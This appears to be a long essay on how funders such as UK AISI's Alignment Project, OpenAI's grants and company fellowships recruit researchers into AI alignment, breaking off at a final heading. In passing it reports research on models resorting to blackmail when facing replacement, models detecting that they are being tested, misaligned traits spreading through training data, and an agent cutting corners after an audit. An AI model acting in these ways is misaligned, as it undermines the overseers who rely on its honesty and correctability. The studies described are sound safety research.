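UK AISI wrote its call for the Alignment Project along these lines. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists questions for particular disciplines, including economics, cognitive science and cryptography, and advises readers to go straight to their own. The Alignment Project also said on LessWrong that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. This makes sense for a funder that wants outsiders, because a list of popular topics would mostly attract people who already work on them.

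UK AISI wanted projects that would either stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, or build systems that do not try. Outsiders may find it easier to help with the first aim, because a cryptographer or an auditing expert can limit what an untrusted system does without knowing how neural networks come to have goals.

The call opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition that included the British government, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world had six weeks to send an expression of interest. They could ask for £50,000 to £1 million. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation in the coalition, Amazon also offered up to £5 million worth of computing.

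The fund's advisers came from several disciplines, including psychology and cryptography. One of them wrote on social media that the fund was open to cognitive scientists and neuroscientists, who were more likely to see the message there than on LessWrong.

The 800 or more applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI assigned each of the 101 shortlisted applicants a Research Sponsor, who worked with them for four weeks on the full proposal, revising its budget, plan and theory of change (an explanation of how the research would make AI safer). A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed the proposals.

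A scientist new to alignment probably benefits most from a specialist's help while she is still settling on her exact question. The sponsors helped applicants at that stage, and this took about a third as long as a summer fellowship. Even the 41 shortlisted applicants who did not get a grant had the chance to learn from that help. But a sponsor who knows what the panel wants could also teach an applicant to describe her existing work in terms that appeal to the panel.

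In November 2025 Irving wrote that his team had found about 100 very promising applications and needed another £13–17 million to fund them. New partners then contributed £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In February 2026 the government announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the total reached £27 million. If Irving was right about the quality of the applications, the fund had more good proposals than it could afford. But he was asking for donations at the time, which gave him a reason to rate the applications highly.

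The average award is about £450,000, roughly what PIBBSS would spend on 20 fellows. The whole round, at about $36 million, is also large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. (Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder.)

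Much of a grant pays people other than the professor who applied for it. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, for example, received funding for five researchers to work full-time for two years on whether AI models can detect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* includes a question about whether projects had to finish within four to six months, and evidently they did not. The length matters for recruitment, because a professor can hardly hire a doctoral student for six months. A student who spends two years on alignment may well stay in the field even if her supervisor moves on.

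UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, after grant-holders report on agreed milestones, and considers an advance payment only in exceptional cases. The holder of a two-year grant of £450,000 would have to spend nearly £19,000 a month before being reimbursed. These terms suit scientists who stay in their departments, because a university can easily cover that spending while an independent researcher may not be able to.

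### Who won the grants?

UK AISI described three of the winning projects when it announced the awards. The winners' institutions have described six more, in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), and notices from the ELLIS Institute and from Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute. In the table, a leader's home field is the discipline in which she has spent most of her research career. Earlier alignment work means a grant, post or organisation devoted to AI alignment or safety before the call opened.

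| Leaders | Subject | Home field | Earlier alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit | An AI system whose reasoning people can inspect | Machine learning | Yes |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Whether models can detect tests | Machine learning | Yes |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | More predictable training | Physics | Ganguli, from 2022 |
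| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Incentives, information and memory | Economics | None apparent |
| Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Misalignment and trust between people and AI | Economics | None apparent |
| Ben Van Roy | A mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system | Engineering | Unclear |
| John Duchi, with Ramesh Johari and Van Roy | The data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Statistics and engineering | Unclear |
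| Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang (two projects) | Trustworthy and secure AI | Statistics | Unclear |

Three of these nine projects clearly come from outside machine learning: the two led by economists, and Silverstein and Ganguli's. The total is seven if we include statisticians and engineers, although Duchi and Van Roy have worked on machine learning for many years. At least three projects had a leader who had already worked on alignment. Only the two economics projects seem to have leaders who are new to both machine learning and alignment.

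The other 51 projects could be quite different from these nine, because UK AISI chose its three examples to show the fund's range, and a university is more likely to publicize a grant won by a prominent professor than one won by an unknown postdoc. Still, the nine projects show that a grant call can reach people whom fellowships would struggle to attract. Bergemann and Morris, who hold named chairs at Yale and MIT, seem unlikely to spend a summer in a shared office in London.

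### What economists can do with an AI system's memory

Bergemann and Morris work on mechanism design and information design. In mechanism design, an economist chooses the rules of a situation so that people who follow their own interests produce a good result. For example, an auctioneer can pick rules under which bidders gain nothing by hiding what they would pay. In information design, the rules stay fixed and the economist chooses what each person knows.

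Part of their project is about how an AI system's behaviour adapts over time to what its users want, and the trade-offs this creates. For example, an assistant that learns a user dislikes long answers may become more pleasant to use but start leaving out warnings.

The other part is about memory. Suppose a company gives an AI agent five jobs and secretly audits one of them, chosen at random. The agent gains 10 by cutting corners on an ordinary job but loses 45 if it does so on the audited one. (These numbers are illustrative.) An agent that doesn't remember its earlier jobs faces a one in five chance of an audit each time. Its expected gain from cutting corners is:

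0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 45 = −1

This agent does all five jobs properly. An agent with a memory behaves just as well until the audit, but if it finds out that the audit is over, it can cut corners on every remaining job without risk. On average, two jobs remain after the audit.

The company could instead draw lots separately before each job, with a one in five chance of an audit each time. The agent's memory would then give it no advantage, but the company wouldn't know how many audits it would have to pay for. Economists are used to comparing whole sets of rules like these, whereas an engineer might test one rule at a time. But economists can't look up the answer, because an employer cannot make employees forget an inspection. UK AISI also says in its summary of the project that memory design may allow people to influence AI systems in ways that are not possible when everyone involved is human.

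Forgetting has a drawback, since an agent needs its memory to finish a long project. It also fails if the agent can recognise an audit in some other way, an ability the ELLIS researchers are studying. The economists' methods also depend on the agent responding fairly consistently to incentives, and a language model may not. An experiment with real models could check this and would be a good use of the computing the fund offers.

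### What physicists can do with training

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers during training. Most optimisers behave roughly like a ball rolling downhill with friction, where height stands for error. The ball comes to rest in a valley, but which one is hard to predict. This is a problem for alignment because two networks can make equally few errors in training and then behave differently in a new situation.

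Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, developed a different optimiser with G. Bruno De Luca, called Energy Conserving Descent. In this one, the ball keeps its energy instead of losing it to friction. It may sound harder to predict the path of a ball that keeps moving, and it is. But physicists have long known how to ignore the path and calculate how much time the ball will spend in each place. In the simplest textbook case, with n adjustable numbers, the time it spends near one setting of those numbers follows this rule:

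time ∝ (E − F)^((n − 2)/2)

Here E is the ball's energy and F is the error at that setting. With 102 numbers and an energy of 10, the ball spends about 360 times as long near a setting with an error of 1 as near one with an error of 2. Energy Conserving Descent has its own equations, but the reasoning is similar. The rule also assumes that the ball wanders widely enough to reach every setting its energy allows, and a real training run might be too short for that.

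With this method, engineers might be able to calculate in advance how likely each kind of solution is. Silverstein and Ganguli plan to test the optimiser at a meaningful scale. They will also check whether a change to the network's attention blocks, which relate words to one another, speeds up training or improves the result. Then they will try to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones.

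This last step is the hardest. If an aligned network and a misaligned one make equally few errors, the rule assigns equal time to a single setting of either kind, so the outcome depends on how many settings of each kind there are. A simple solution may well have more settings. Engineers could learn from the physics that they are likely to get a misaligned network, and perhaps how to change the odds, but somebody else has to work out which solutions are aligned.

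### How other funders wrote their calls

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had earlier tried to fund professors in their own departments. In April 2022 it recommended about $16.6 million for alignment projects that worked with deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's language models. It grouped the winners by research direction, including interpretability, forecasting risks and better use of human feedback. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists David Bau, Roger Grosse and others who already worked on machine learning. Ganguli, who works in applied physics as well as on neural networks, was one of the few exceptions.

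These awards probably led professors to take up new questions but drew few of them into a new discipline. A call for work on deep learning offers little to an economist who has never trained a neural network.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, chose subjects at least as technical but reached different people. *Funded projects* describes the teams in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme as experts in category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine), formal verification (proving that a program does what its specification requires) and sociotechnical integration (fitting a technology to the people and organisations that use it). A funding call can therefore be extremely technical and still recruit from outside machine learning, as long as the techniques belong to another field.

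ARIA also expects applicants to read more before they start writing. Its *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) strongly recommends that they first read two other documents, about the programme's thesis and the wider area of research behind it. UK AISI instead told applicants to skip to the questions for their own discipline. ARIA's approach should produce projects that fit together better, but UK AISI's takes less of a busy professor's time, because she can apply as soon as she recognises a question.

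Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and ARIA were among the Alignment Project's original backers. Each backer could score the applications by its own criteria. Canada, for instance, had set aside up to $1 million for Canadian research, which paid for Kong and Jiang's two projects. The Alignment Project therefore worked partly as a common application form, letting a scientist reach a dozen funders with one proposal. This especially helps outsiders, who are the least likely to know which funders exist.

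### The second round

When UK AISI announced the first awards, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, it had posted a notice on *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar program was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. UK AISI gave no reason. Irving and others who had run the fund had left to start Resolution, which may have contributed, but a shortage of money or a change in government priorities could also have played a part.

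A missed funding round does less damage to a professor with a permanent post than to someone who has left a job to work on alignment, but it still makes it harder for the professor to turn one project into a line of research. A student hired on a two-year grant will need more money to finish a doctorate, and if the professor can't get it from an alignment funder, she may have to move the student to another subject. Resolution says it may pass some of its funding on to other groups. It does not plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring.

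### New research or a new label?

Scientists are good at describing the same research in different ways for different funders. A physicist who has already planned a paper on faster training could add two paragraphs about safety to her grant application, win £450,000 and publish the same paper. UK AISI made this easier by writing questions that each discipline would recognise, because scientists can answer questions close to their existing work without changing it much.

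UK AISI's selection criteria only partly guard against funding work that applicants would have done anyway. To count as innovative, a proposal has to go beyond small improvements on existing work. But research can be new, relevant and well planned even if the applicant was about to do it without the grant. For its separate Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, UK AISI wants research that would not happen without the money. This is the right requirement, but almost any applicant will claim to meet it.

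Both projects described above seem to mix work that might have been done for other reasons with work more specific to AI. Silverstein and De Luca had developed their optimiser before the grant, and anyone who trains neural networks would want to know whether it is faster. Ganguli already had alignment funding in 2022, so this grant did not introduce him to the subject. But the comparison of aligned and misaligned solutions looks new, and there would be little reason for it except to make AI safer. Similarly, economists might have studied how assistants adapt to their users without any interest in alignment, but the work on deliberate forgetting starts from something only machines can do.

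Relabelling old work as alignment research is sometimes useful. A theorem about auctions may also solve an alignment problem, and Gabriel Weil proposed using punitive damages, an existing legal remedy, to reduce AI risk. But the old work is already published, so the grant should pay only for adapting it.

The subject of a finished paper is not enough to show whether a grant brought in scientists from another discipline either. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), an early paper from the Alignment Project, is about an extra stage of training meant to make language models behave better. It builds on recent work at OpenAI and Anthropic and is clearly alignment research, not relabelled physics or economics. But that is no evidence that the fund drew in researchers from another discipline. The team also thanks Coefficient Giving for funding, so it is hard to know what either funder made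 possible.

Better evidence would come from comparing a proposal with the same group's earlier work. If every sentence about alignment could be deleted without changing the theorems or experiments, the label is probably the only new part. Hiring is also informative, because a professor who takes on a doctoral student to work on AI oversight has made a larger commitment than a paragraph in a grant application. The group's measurements matter too, since checking how a network behaves when nobody is supervising it contributes to alignment, while reporting only how quickly a method trains the network is ordinary machine learning.

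UK AISI is well placed to carry out these checks because it has each shortlisted applicant's expression of interest and full proposal, so it can see what changed during the four weeks with a sponsor. If the research questions changed, the sponsor moved the work towards alignment, but if only the introduction changed, the sponsor mostly helped present the same research as alignment work. UK AISI could also compare both documents with the final report that grant-holders have to submit.

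Tracking the 41 shortlisted applicants who did not get a grant could be even more useful. If 30 of them carry out their projects within three years without other money for alignment, the grants will have paid largely for research that would have happened anyway. If only five do, most of the funded work probably needed the money. The comparison would be imperfect because the panel presumably turned down the weaker proposals, so UK AISI would learn most from the applicants who only just missed. But it would cost very little compared with £27 million, and the applicants have already written down what they intended to do.

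## What have AI companies' grants and outside fellowships recruited?

The Alignment Project sorted its questions by discipline so that economists and cryptographers could find the ones in their fields. About a year and a half earlier, OpenAI had run a grant call that was just as open to people new to alignment, but nearly all of its topics were in machine learning. AI companies have since recruited many more outsiders through fellowships. The companies can offer computing power, mentors who build the newest models and a chance of a job, which a charity would struggle to match, but the companies also have a large say in what newcomers work on.

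### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. That December, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, it offered $10 million to outside researchers. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes awards of $100,000 to $2 million for university laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. Projects could last one to two years, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*. Graduate students could instead apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks of the February 2024 deadline.

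In return, OpenAI asked only for a short email every quarter and public results at the end. It hoped to pay the computing money directly to graduate students so that they could decide how to spend it without going through their universities. These terms are generous for a newcomer who already has a good project. Someone who needed help finding one would have got less from the program, because OpenAI offered a group chat with its researchers and planned office hours, but no assigned mentors.

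It is unclear how much of the money came from OpenAI. One online commenter claimed that at least half came from Schmidt's philanthropy. OpenAI's announcement does not give a split, and in For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped set up the grants, only thanked Schmidt for his support. According to a note attached to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a talk by Collin Burns of OpenAI, more than $2 million intended for prizes went into the grants instead. If that was OpenAI's money, Schmidt paid less than 80% of the total. The commenter could be right, but nobody involved seems to have confirmed the claim.

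The first topic on OpenAI's list was weak-to-strong generalisation, which is about what a capable system learns from a less capable supervisor. People will be the weak supervisors of systems smarter than they are, but researchers can study the problem now by having a small language model play the part of the person. Suppose the small model answers 60% of test questions correctly, and a larger model would reach 90% if engineers trained it on correct answers. The researcher instead trains the larger model on the small model's answers, including the mistakes. If the larger model then scores 80%, it has recovered two-thirds of the gap:

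(80 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 2/3

If it scores 60%, it has done no better than its teacher. (These numbers are illustrative.) An education researcher might have useful ideas about why some pupils surpass their teachers, but she would have to train neural networks to test them here.

The other topics were similar. OpenAI wanted research on interpretability, including a lie detector for AI systems, and on making models honest and harder to attack. Scalable oversight was the topic closest to another discipline, since psychologists know a lot about how people check claims, but OpenAI asked how AI systems could help people check them, which is mostly an engineering question. On the program's main page, OpenAI called alignment "a solvable machine learning problem".

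The call was therefore open to newcomers, but it mainly suited machine-learning researchers who had worked on other topics. An economist could apply, but she would have had to come up with her own research question and convince machine-learning specialists that it mattered.

### Who received the grants?

OpenAI does not seem to have published a full list of recipients. The smallest ordinary award was $100,000, so there were at most about 100 of them, and probably far fewer. Two recipients can be identified from what they or their universities published, which is too few to show whom the program recruited.

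One grant went to a team at the University of Oxford. University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) names Philip Torr, who holds a chair in computer vision and machine learning, as the project's leader. The proposal centred on doctoral student Constantin Venhoff's plans to study the internal reasoning of language models. Torr and Christian Schroeder de Witt would supervise him, and Ani Calinescu, who works on AI and machine learning in the computer science department, would join the team. The collaborators were engineers and computer scientists who all worked on AI, though the university called the project interdisciplinary.

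The grant was to fund Venhoff's doctorate. Doctorates in Britain usually take three or four years, so he was probably still working on the subject in 2025, and perhaps in 2026. These dates are inferred from the plan, because the university announced the grant before there were any results. Torr's group already had AI safety projects, so the grant may have added a student to existing work more than it changed Torr's main subject.

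The other identifiable recipient is one of the many people who wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). The acknowledgements give only the initials RS and mention support from Stanford Data Science and a Superalignment grant. The paper appeared in July 2024, about four months after OpenAI's deadline for replying to applicants, so RS may well have started on it before the grant. The paper alone does not show RS's home field or whether RS was still working on alignment a year or two later.

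The University of Oxford puts the acceptance rate for OpenAI's grants below 2%. If the average award was $250,000, OpenAI made 40 awards, which implies more than 2,000 applicants. Many people evidently wanted to do this research, but there is no public record of how many came from outside machine learning.

### What happened when OpenAI dissolved the team?

In May 2024, about two months after applicants were due to hear back, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research. But OpenAI did not cancel all the grants. The University of Oxford announced its award six months later and still expected the money to pay for Venhoff's research.

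OpenAI was apparently less reliable towards its own team, which had been promised 20% of the company's computing power when it was formed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said the company never delivered this. An outside grant may have been safer than an internal promise, since a company can reassign computing power more quietly than it can take money back from a university.

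Grant-holders did lose some contacts. OpenAI had offered them conversations with its alignment researchers, and both of the team's leaders had helped set up the grants. A newcomer without a mentor might have relied on those conversations to find her next project or job. OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well, but it does not appear to have held a second round. Its 2026 announcements of other support for outside researchers do not mention the Fast Grants.

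### The fellowships and the residency

Anthropic and OpenAI have also brought in newcomers to work with their own researchers. The table compares three such programs. The Residency's size and hiring record come from Lazarus (2025), *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, and the size of Anthropic's second cohort comes from Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025). All other figures are the companies' own.

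| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Residency | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort | March 2025 | April 2022 | September 2026 |
| Length | Four months, originally six | Six months | Nearly five months |
| Size | 10–15 planned at first, 32 in the second cohort, more than 200 in total | About 30 a year | One pilot cohort |
| Who can apply | Anyone who can do the research; no PhD or machine-learning experience required | People from outside AI with very strong mathematics and programming | Researchers, engineers and practitioners, including social scientists |
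| Backgrounds | Physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity | OpenAI seeks people from physics, mathematics and neuroscience | Too early to say |
| Published work | Over 65% of fellows | Posts by some residents | A paper, benchmark or dataset due by February 2027 |
| Hired by the company | Over 35% of past fellows | Nearly all who perform well get an offer | Too early to say |

Anthropic's program is by far the larger of the two alignment fellowships in the table. If 35% of 200 fellows joined the company, that is about 70 people, nearly as many as PIBBSS has alumni. The number may be lower, because the 200 could include fellows who have not finished. In a job advertisement from when the program ran twice a year, Anthropic credited the fellowship and similar programs with most of its Alignment Science team's recent papers and new hires. The fellowship is therefore a major source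 of staff for the company as well as a way into the field.

Anthropic's fellowship mostly recruits people whose technical skills transfer directly. Anthropic first aimed the program at mid-career technical professionals and looked for exceptional technical ability even in people new to AI safety. Some fellows were already familiar with the subject. Bilgehan Sel, who joined the second cohort as a doctoral student in computer engineering, had been discussing AI safety with his adviser, according to Virginia Tech. Anthropic does not break down its results by home field, so outsiders cannot tell whether physicists publish or get jobs as often as computer scientists do.

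The fellows' best-known work is original but does not obviously draw on other disciplines. In a project on subliminal learning, for example, fellows gave a language model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, even after researchers had carefully filtered the data, but only between models built from the same base model. This matters for alignment because companies often train new models on text written by older ones.

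In another project, fellows put 16 leading models in charge of email at fictional companies. Models from several developers resorted to blackmail or other harmful behaviour when they faced replacement or a conflict over their goals. Other fellows released tools for tracing some of the internal steps by which a model reaches an answer. Much of this is valuable alignment research by people who might otherwise have worked on something else. But the program seems to have moved people into alignment without bringing in many ideas from their previous fields.

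OpenAI's Residency recruits from further outside machine learning, but it isn't an alignment program. OpenAI set it up for researchers and engineers who do not currently focus on AI, replacing two earlier programs that had relied more on coursework. Residents spend six months working on active projects with OpenAI's teams, at a salary of $210,000 a year. OpenAI presents the Residency as a way to help build artificial general intelligence, and in *Residency 2026* it promises work that will "push the boundaries of AI". A neuroscientist could therefore join, get a permanent job and spend her career making AI systems more capable, which would not count as recruitment to alignment.

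The Residency's hiring record is also less clear than it looks. Its program manager, Jackie Hehir, said that everyone who had received an offer by mid-2025 had accepted, Lazarus reported. But the claim that nearly all residents receive offers covers only those "who perform well", and in its 2026 advertisement OpenAI says only that it may consider some residents for permanent posts.

The Safety Fellowship is the only one of the three that lists social science among the backgrounds it wants. OpenAI (2026) includes ethics and the oversight of AI agents among its priorities, so a philosopher or an organisational psychologist could plausibly find a topic. But applicants had to provide references, which could favour people alignment researchers already know. OpenAI also wanted empirical, technically strong work, which suits an experimental psychologist better than a legal theorist. The first fellows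 started only last month, and their backgrounds will be better evidence of whom the program recruits than the invitation to apply was.

### Should companies choose the questions?

Working with a company can get a newcomer's research into use quickly. One Anthropic fellow worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and found a way to block many attacks of the same kind using only a few examples. According to Anthropic, this method became a key part of the protections it introduced for more dangerous models. An academic who published the same method might have waited years for a company to try it, or never learned whether it worked in practice.

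Companies can also support experiments that need more computing than a university can afford. Access to their models is a weaker argument for some of these programs, such as OpenAI's safety fellowship, which gives fellows credits to use its models but doesn't let them see the company's internal systems. Other researchers can buy similar access with a grant, so the mentors are probably more useful to a fellow than access to the models.

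The drawback is that the company decides which questions fellows can study. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects that fit the company's priorities, and fellows choose among them and shape them further. Shimi's worry about newcomers adopting a mentor's assumptions applies here on a larger scale, because one company has trained more than 200 people. An economist who wanted to study whether competition leads AI companies to neglect safety couldn't do so if no mentor offered the project, even if nobody at the company forbade it. Fellows who hope for a job at the company also have a reason to pick questions it favors.

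The blackmail experiments show that Anthropic lets fellows publish unflattering results about AI models. But such results can help the company fix its models, while a finding that it should slow down or change its business would be much less welcome. Independent programs are freer to support work on such questions. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, paid Gallow while he criticised an argument that many people in the field relied on.

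A company can also lose interest. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, its AGI Readiness team (in October 2024) and its Mission Alignment team (in February 2026). OpenAI announced the Safety Fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation into the company's treatment of safety. The Next Web questions whether outside fellows can replace in-house researchers.

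They probably can't, since a fellow without access to internal systems cannot examine a model before its release or argue against releasing it. The timing is weaker evidence against the fellowship. OpenAI had to arrange mentors and desks in Berkeley, so it presumably planned the program before the article appeared, although it could have chosen the announcement date. The fellows' research could still be good whatever the company's motives. But OpenAI has often reorganised its safety work, which is a risk for anyone leaving a permanent job for a pilot program.

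### Letting somebody else choose

In 2026 OpenAI took a different approach and gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the money would fund more of the proposals UK AISI had already vetted, without influencing how the institute chose them. The gift was about a fifth of the fund, enough for 12 projects of average size.

OpenAI's reasons for the gift are close to the usual arguments for independent research. It said companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research, and that today's main methods might stop working as AI improves. In that case, the field would need people who had already been developing other ideas. A company has little reason to hire many such people, because most of their ideas will probably never help its products.

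This arrangement probably funded work further from machine learning than the Fast Grants did. According to UK AISI, the winning projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science, none of which OpenAI had listed in its own call. OpenAI did not need the expertise to pick winners in those fields. But it also gave up the chance to train future employees or steer the research towards its own systems, which may be why companies also spend so much on fellowships.

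Outside selection does not make the funding permanent, however. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic funders created the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, managed it at first. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who received more than $5 million in total. They include biosecurity specialists and a University of Toronto team studying how sanctions could regulate groups of AI agents, an idea with a long history in the social sciences.

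In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, took over the fund. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects on urgent problems in AI safety and security. Such projects may well be useful but leave little room for the exploratory research that OpenAI thinks independent scientists should do.

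## Do workshops and theory institutes turn interest into research?

Exploratory research seldom starts with a grant proposal, because a scientist new to alignment does not yet know what to propose. A workshop is an inexpensive way to find out. Over a few days, alignment researchers can restate a problem in terms a mathematician already uses, and she can tell them whether her field has a method for it. She also sees whether colleagues she respects take the subject seriously, and she may leave with a collaborator.

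Researchers can do more in a semester than in a short workshop. The Simons Institute in Berkeley, for example, hosts theoretical computer scientists for months at a time and has held workshops on alignment and AI safety. Visitors who stay that long can try to prove something, fail, and try again with the same people nearby. But they eventually return to their teaching and to students who work on other subjects. Unless someone then funds a postdoc or a research assistant, they have to fit the new project into their spare time.

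Few organisers publish enough to show what visitors do afterwards. The best-documented case is singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that hardly anyone in alignment had heard of before 2023.

### What singular learning theory studies

Singular learning theory connects statistics with algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with his students and collaborators over about 20 years. The mathematician Daniel Murfet explained to Filan (2024), in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that the theory applies to models that break a basic assumption of ordinary statistics.

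The assumption is that any change to a model's adjustable numbers changes its predictions. This is true of a straight line, where a different slope gives a different line, but false for neural networks. In many of them, doubling the numbers leading into an artificial neuron and halving the numbers leading out gives exactly the same answers.

Some solutions leave more freedom than others to change the model's numbers without making it worse. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how little of this freedom there is near a particular solution, and a lower coefficient means a simpler solution. In the simplest cases, it is half the number of independent directions in which a small change makes the model worse. With ten adjustable numbers, a solution that needs all ten to be right has a coefficient of 5, and one that leaves two of them free has a coefficient of 4.

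The theory is about an ideal learner, which considers every possible setting of the numbers and revises its beliefs as examples arrive. After n examples, and ignoring some smaller terms, it favours the solution with the lowest total of:

nL + λ log n

Here L is the solution's average error. Suppose, for illustration, that the simpler solution has an average error of 0.11 and the more complex one 0.10. After 200 examples, their totals are 43.2 and 46.5, so the learner favours the simpler solution by about 27 to 1. After 1,000 examples, the totals are 137.6 and 134.5, and it favours the complex one by about 22 to 1. Theorists call this kind of switch a phase transition, the term physicists use for water turning to ice.

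If real networks go through similar switches during training, researchers could look for the moments when a new ability forms, even if the error rate barely changes. Ideally, they could stop training when a network starts to become deceptive. But engineers train networks by repeatedly adjusting a single set of numbers, which is not how the ideal learner learns, so researchers have to check whether the theory's predictions still hold.

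### How Murfet came to alignment

Murfet was an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne. He told Filan that he became interested in deep learning after DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo and some early evidence that larger systems improve predictably. He opened Watanabe's textbook, decided that geometry could not possibly be useful for statistics, and put it away, but he later came back to it.

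Then Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel emailed to ask how the theory could apply to alignment. Murfet did not get to the first email, but Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, and Murfet replied that he didn't think the theory was useful for that. The alignment research he could follow as a mathematician, such as Vanessa Kosoy's, seemed only distantly related to the statistics of learning.

Murfet changed his mind as he read more and talked to people, especially Matt Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student who cared about alignment. He already knew Norbert Wiener's warnings about machines with the wrong purpose, but had not thought them urgent while AI did not work. Another reason was that he did mathematics to contribute something that might otherwise have taken decades to arrive, and this seemed less worthwhile if machines would soon do the same work for a few cents.

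Murfet also found a version of the problem he could work on. Nate Soares had argued that an AI system's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Murfet restates this as a question about which patterns in the training data a network stores most robustly. Arithmetic explains many things in the world, so a network may keep it when circumstances change, but it may store the examples of good behaviour that engineers add less robustly. Murfet hopes that geometry can eventually distinguish the more robust patterns from the less robust ones.

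Organisers hope workshops will produce this kind of translation, but Murfet seems to have done much of it through reading, conversation and seminars. In a funding request on Manifund, he and his colleagues trace his first plan for using the theory in alignment to metauni, an online learning community he had founded.

PIBBSS credits Gietelink Oldenziel with starting the whole line of research by scouting Murfet. He sat on PIBBSS's board, so this is a friendly account, although Murfet's own account also gives him a large role. Sending persistent emails takes very little time or money, but it would help to know how many other mathematicians he wrote to, because success stories leave out those who never replied.

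### The meetings of 2023

The first meeting, in June and July 2023, was partly a course. According to *Singularities against the Singularity*, the organisers planned a week of online lectures for people with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree, then a week in Berkeley for advanced talks and collaboration. They also planned a weekend hackathon to build new tools. The lectures were to cover thermodynamics and algebraic geometry as well as alignment and interpretability, so that participants from each side could learn some of the other's subject. Lin (2023) announced in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* that the first week would be live-streamed from the Topos Institute, a mathematics research organisation. The organisers reported on Manifund that there were roughly 140 online participants and 40 in person.

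Watanabe, who founded the theory, gave the keynote address to introduce it to newcomers. For the second week, the organisers chose a known piece of interpretability research on how small networks represent more features than they have neurons. This gave the mathematicians a network simple enough to analyse by hand and a question that alignment researchers already cared about.

Some people came out of curiosity. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on alignment research, had earlier heard about the theory from Jesse Hoogland, one of the organisers, and told him to follow his dreams. He later took a week off to listen to the lectures. Attending did not convince everyone. *My hopes for alignment* is by someone who went to the Berkeley meeting but credits a later experiment with changing his mind about mathematics in alignment. In that experiment, Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob tested the theory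 on a network trained to do modular addition, the way people add hours on a clock. He thought some of the theory's predictions held "with spooky accuracy". The meeting had at least given him enough background to see why the result mattered.

Two smaller meetings followed within five months. In September, researchers met for four days at the University of Amsterdam. *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions* describes an opening day of background talks from each discipline, followed by a closer look at a new paper on measuring the learning coefficient. In November, the Berkeley organisers held an eight-day conference at Wytham Abbey in Oxford. *Apply now for the DevInterp 2023 Fall Summit* reports that the conference filled up.

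Murfet traces a specific idea to a meeting at Wytham, presumably this one. Alignment researchers including Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger had used arguments about learners that favour short programs to think about what training might produce. After talking to logicians at the meeting, Murfet and his student Will Troiani saw that, under the theory, the ideal learner may instead favour longer programs that tolerate errors, because a short program is no use if one error ruins it. Murfet later wrote this up for LessWrong. He proved it only for an unusual kind of theoretical computer and warned Filan against applying it directly to neural networks. Still, he can name the people, the place and the result, which is much better evidence than a general report of good conversations.

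### From an agenda to an organisation

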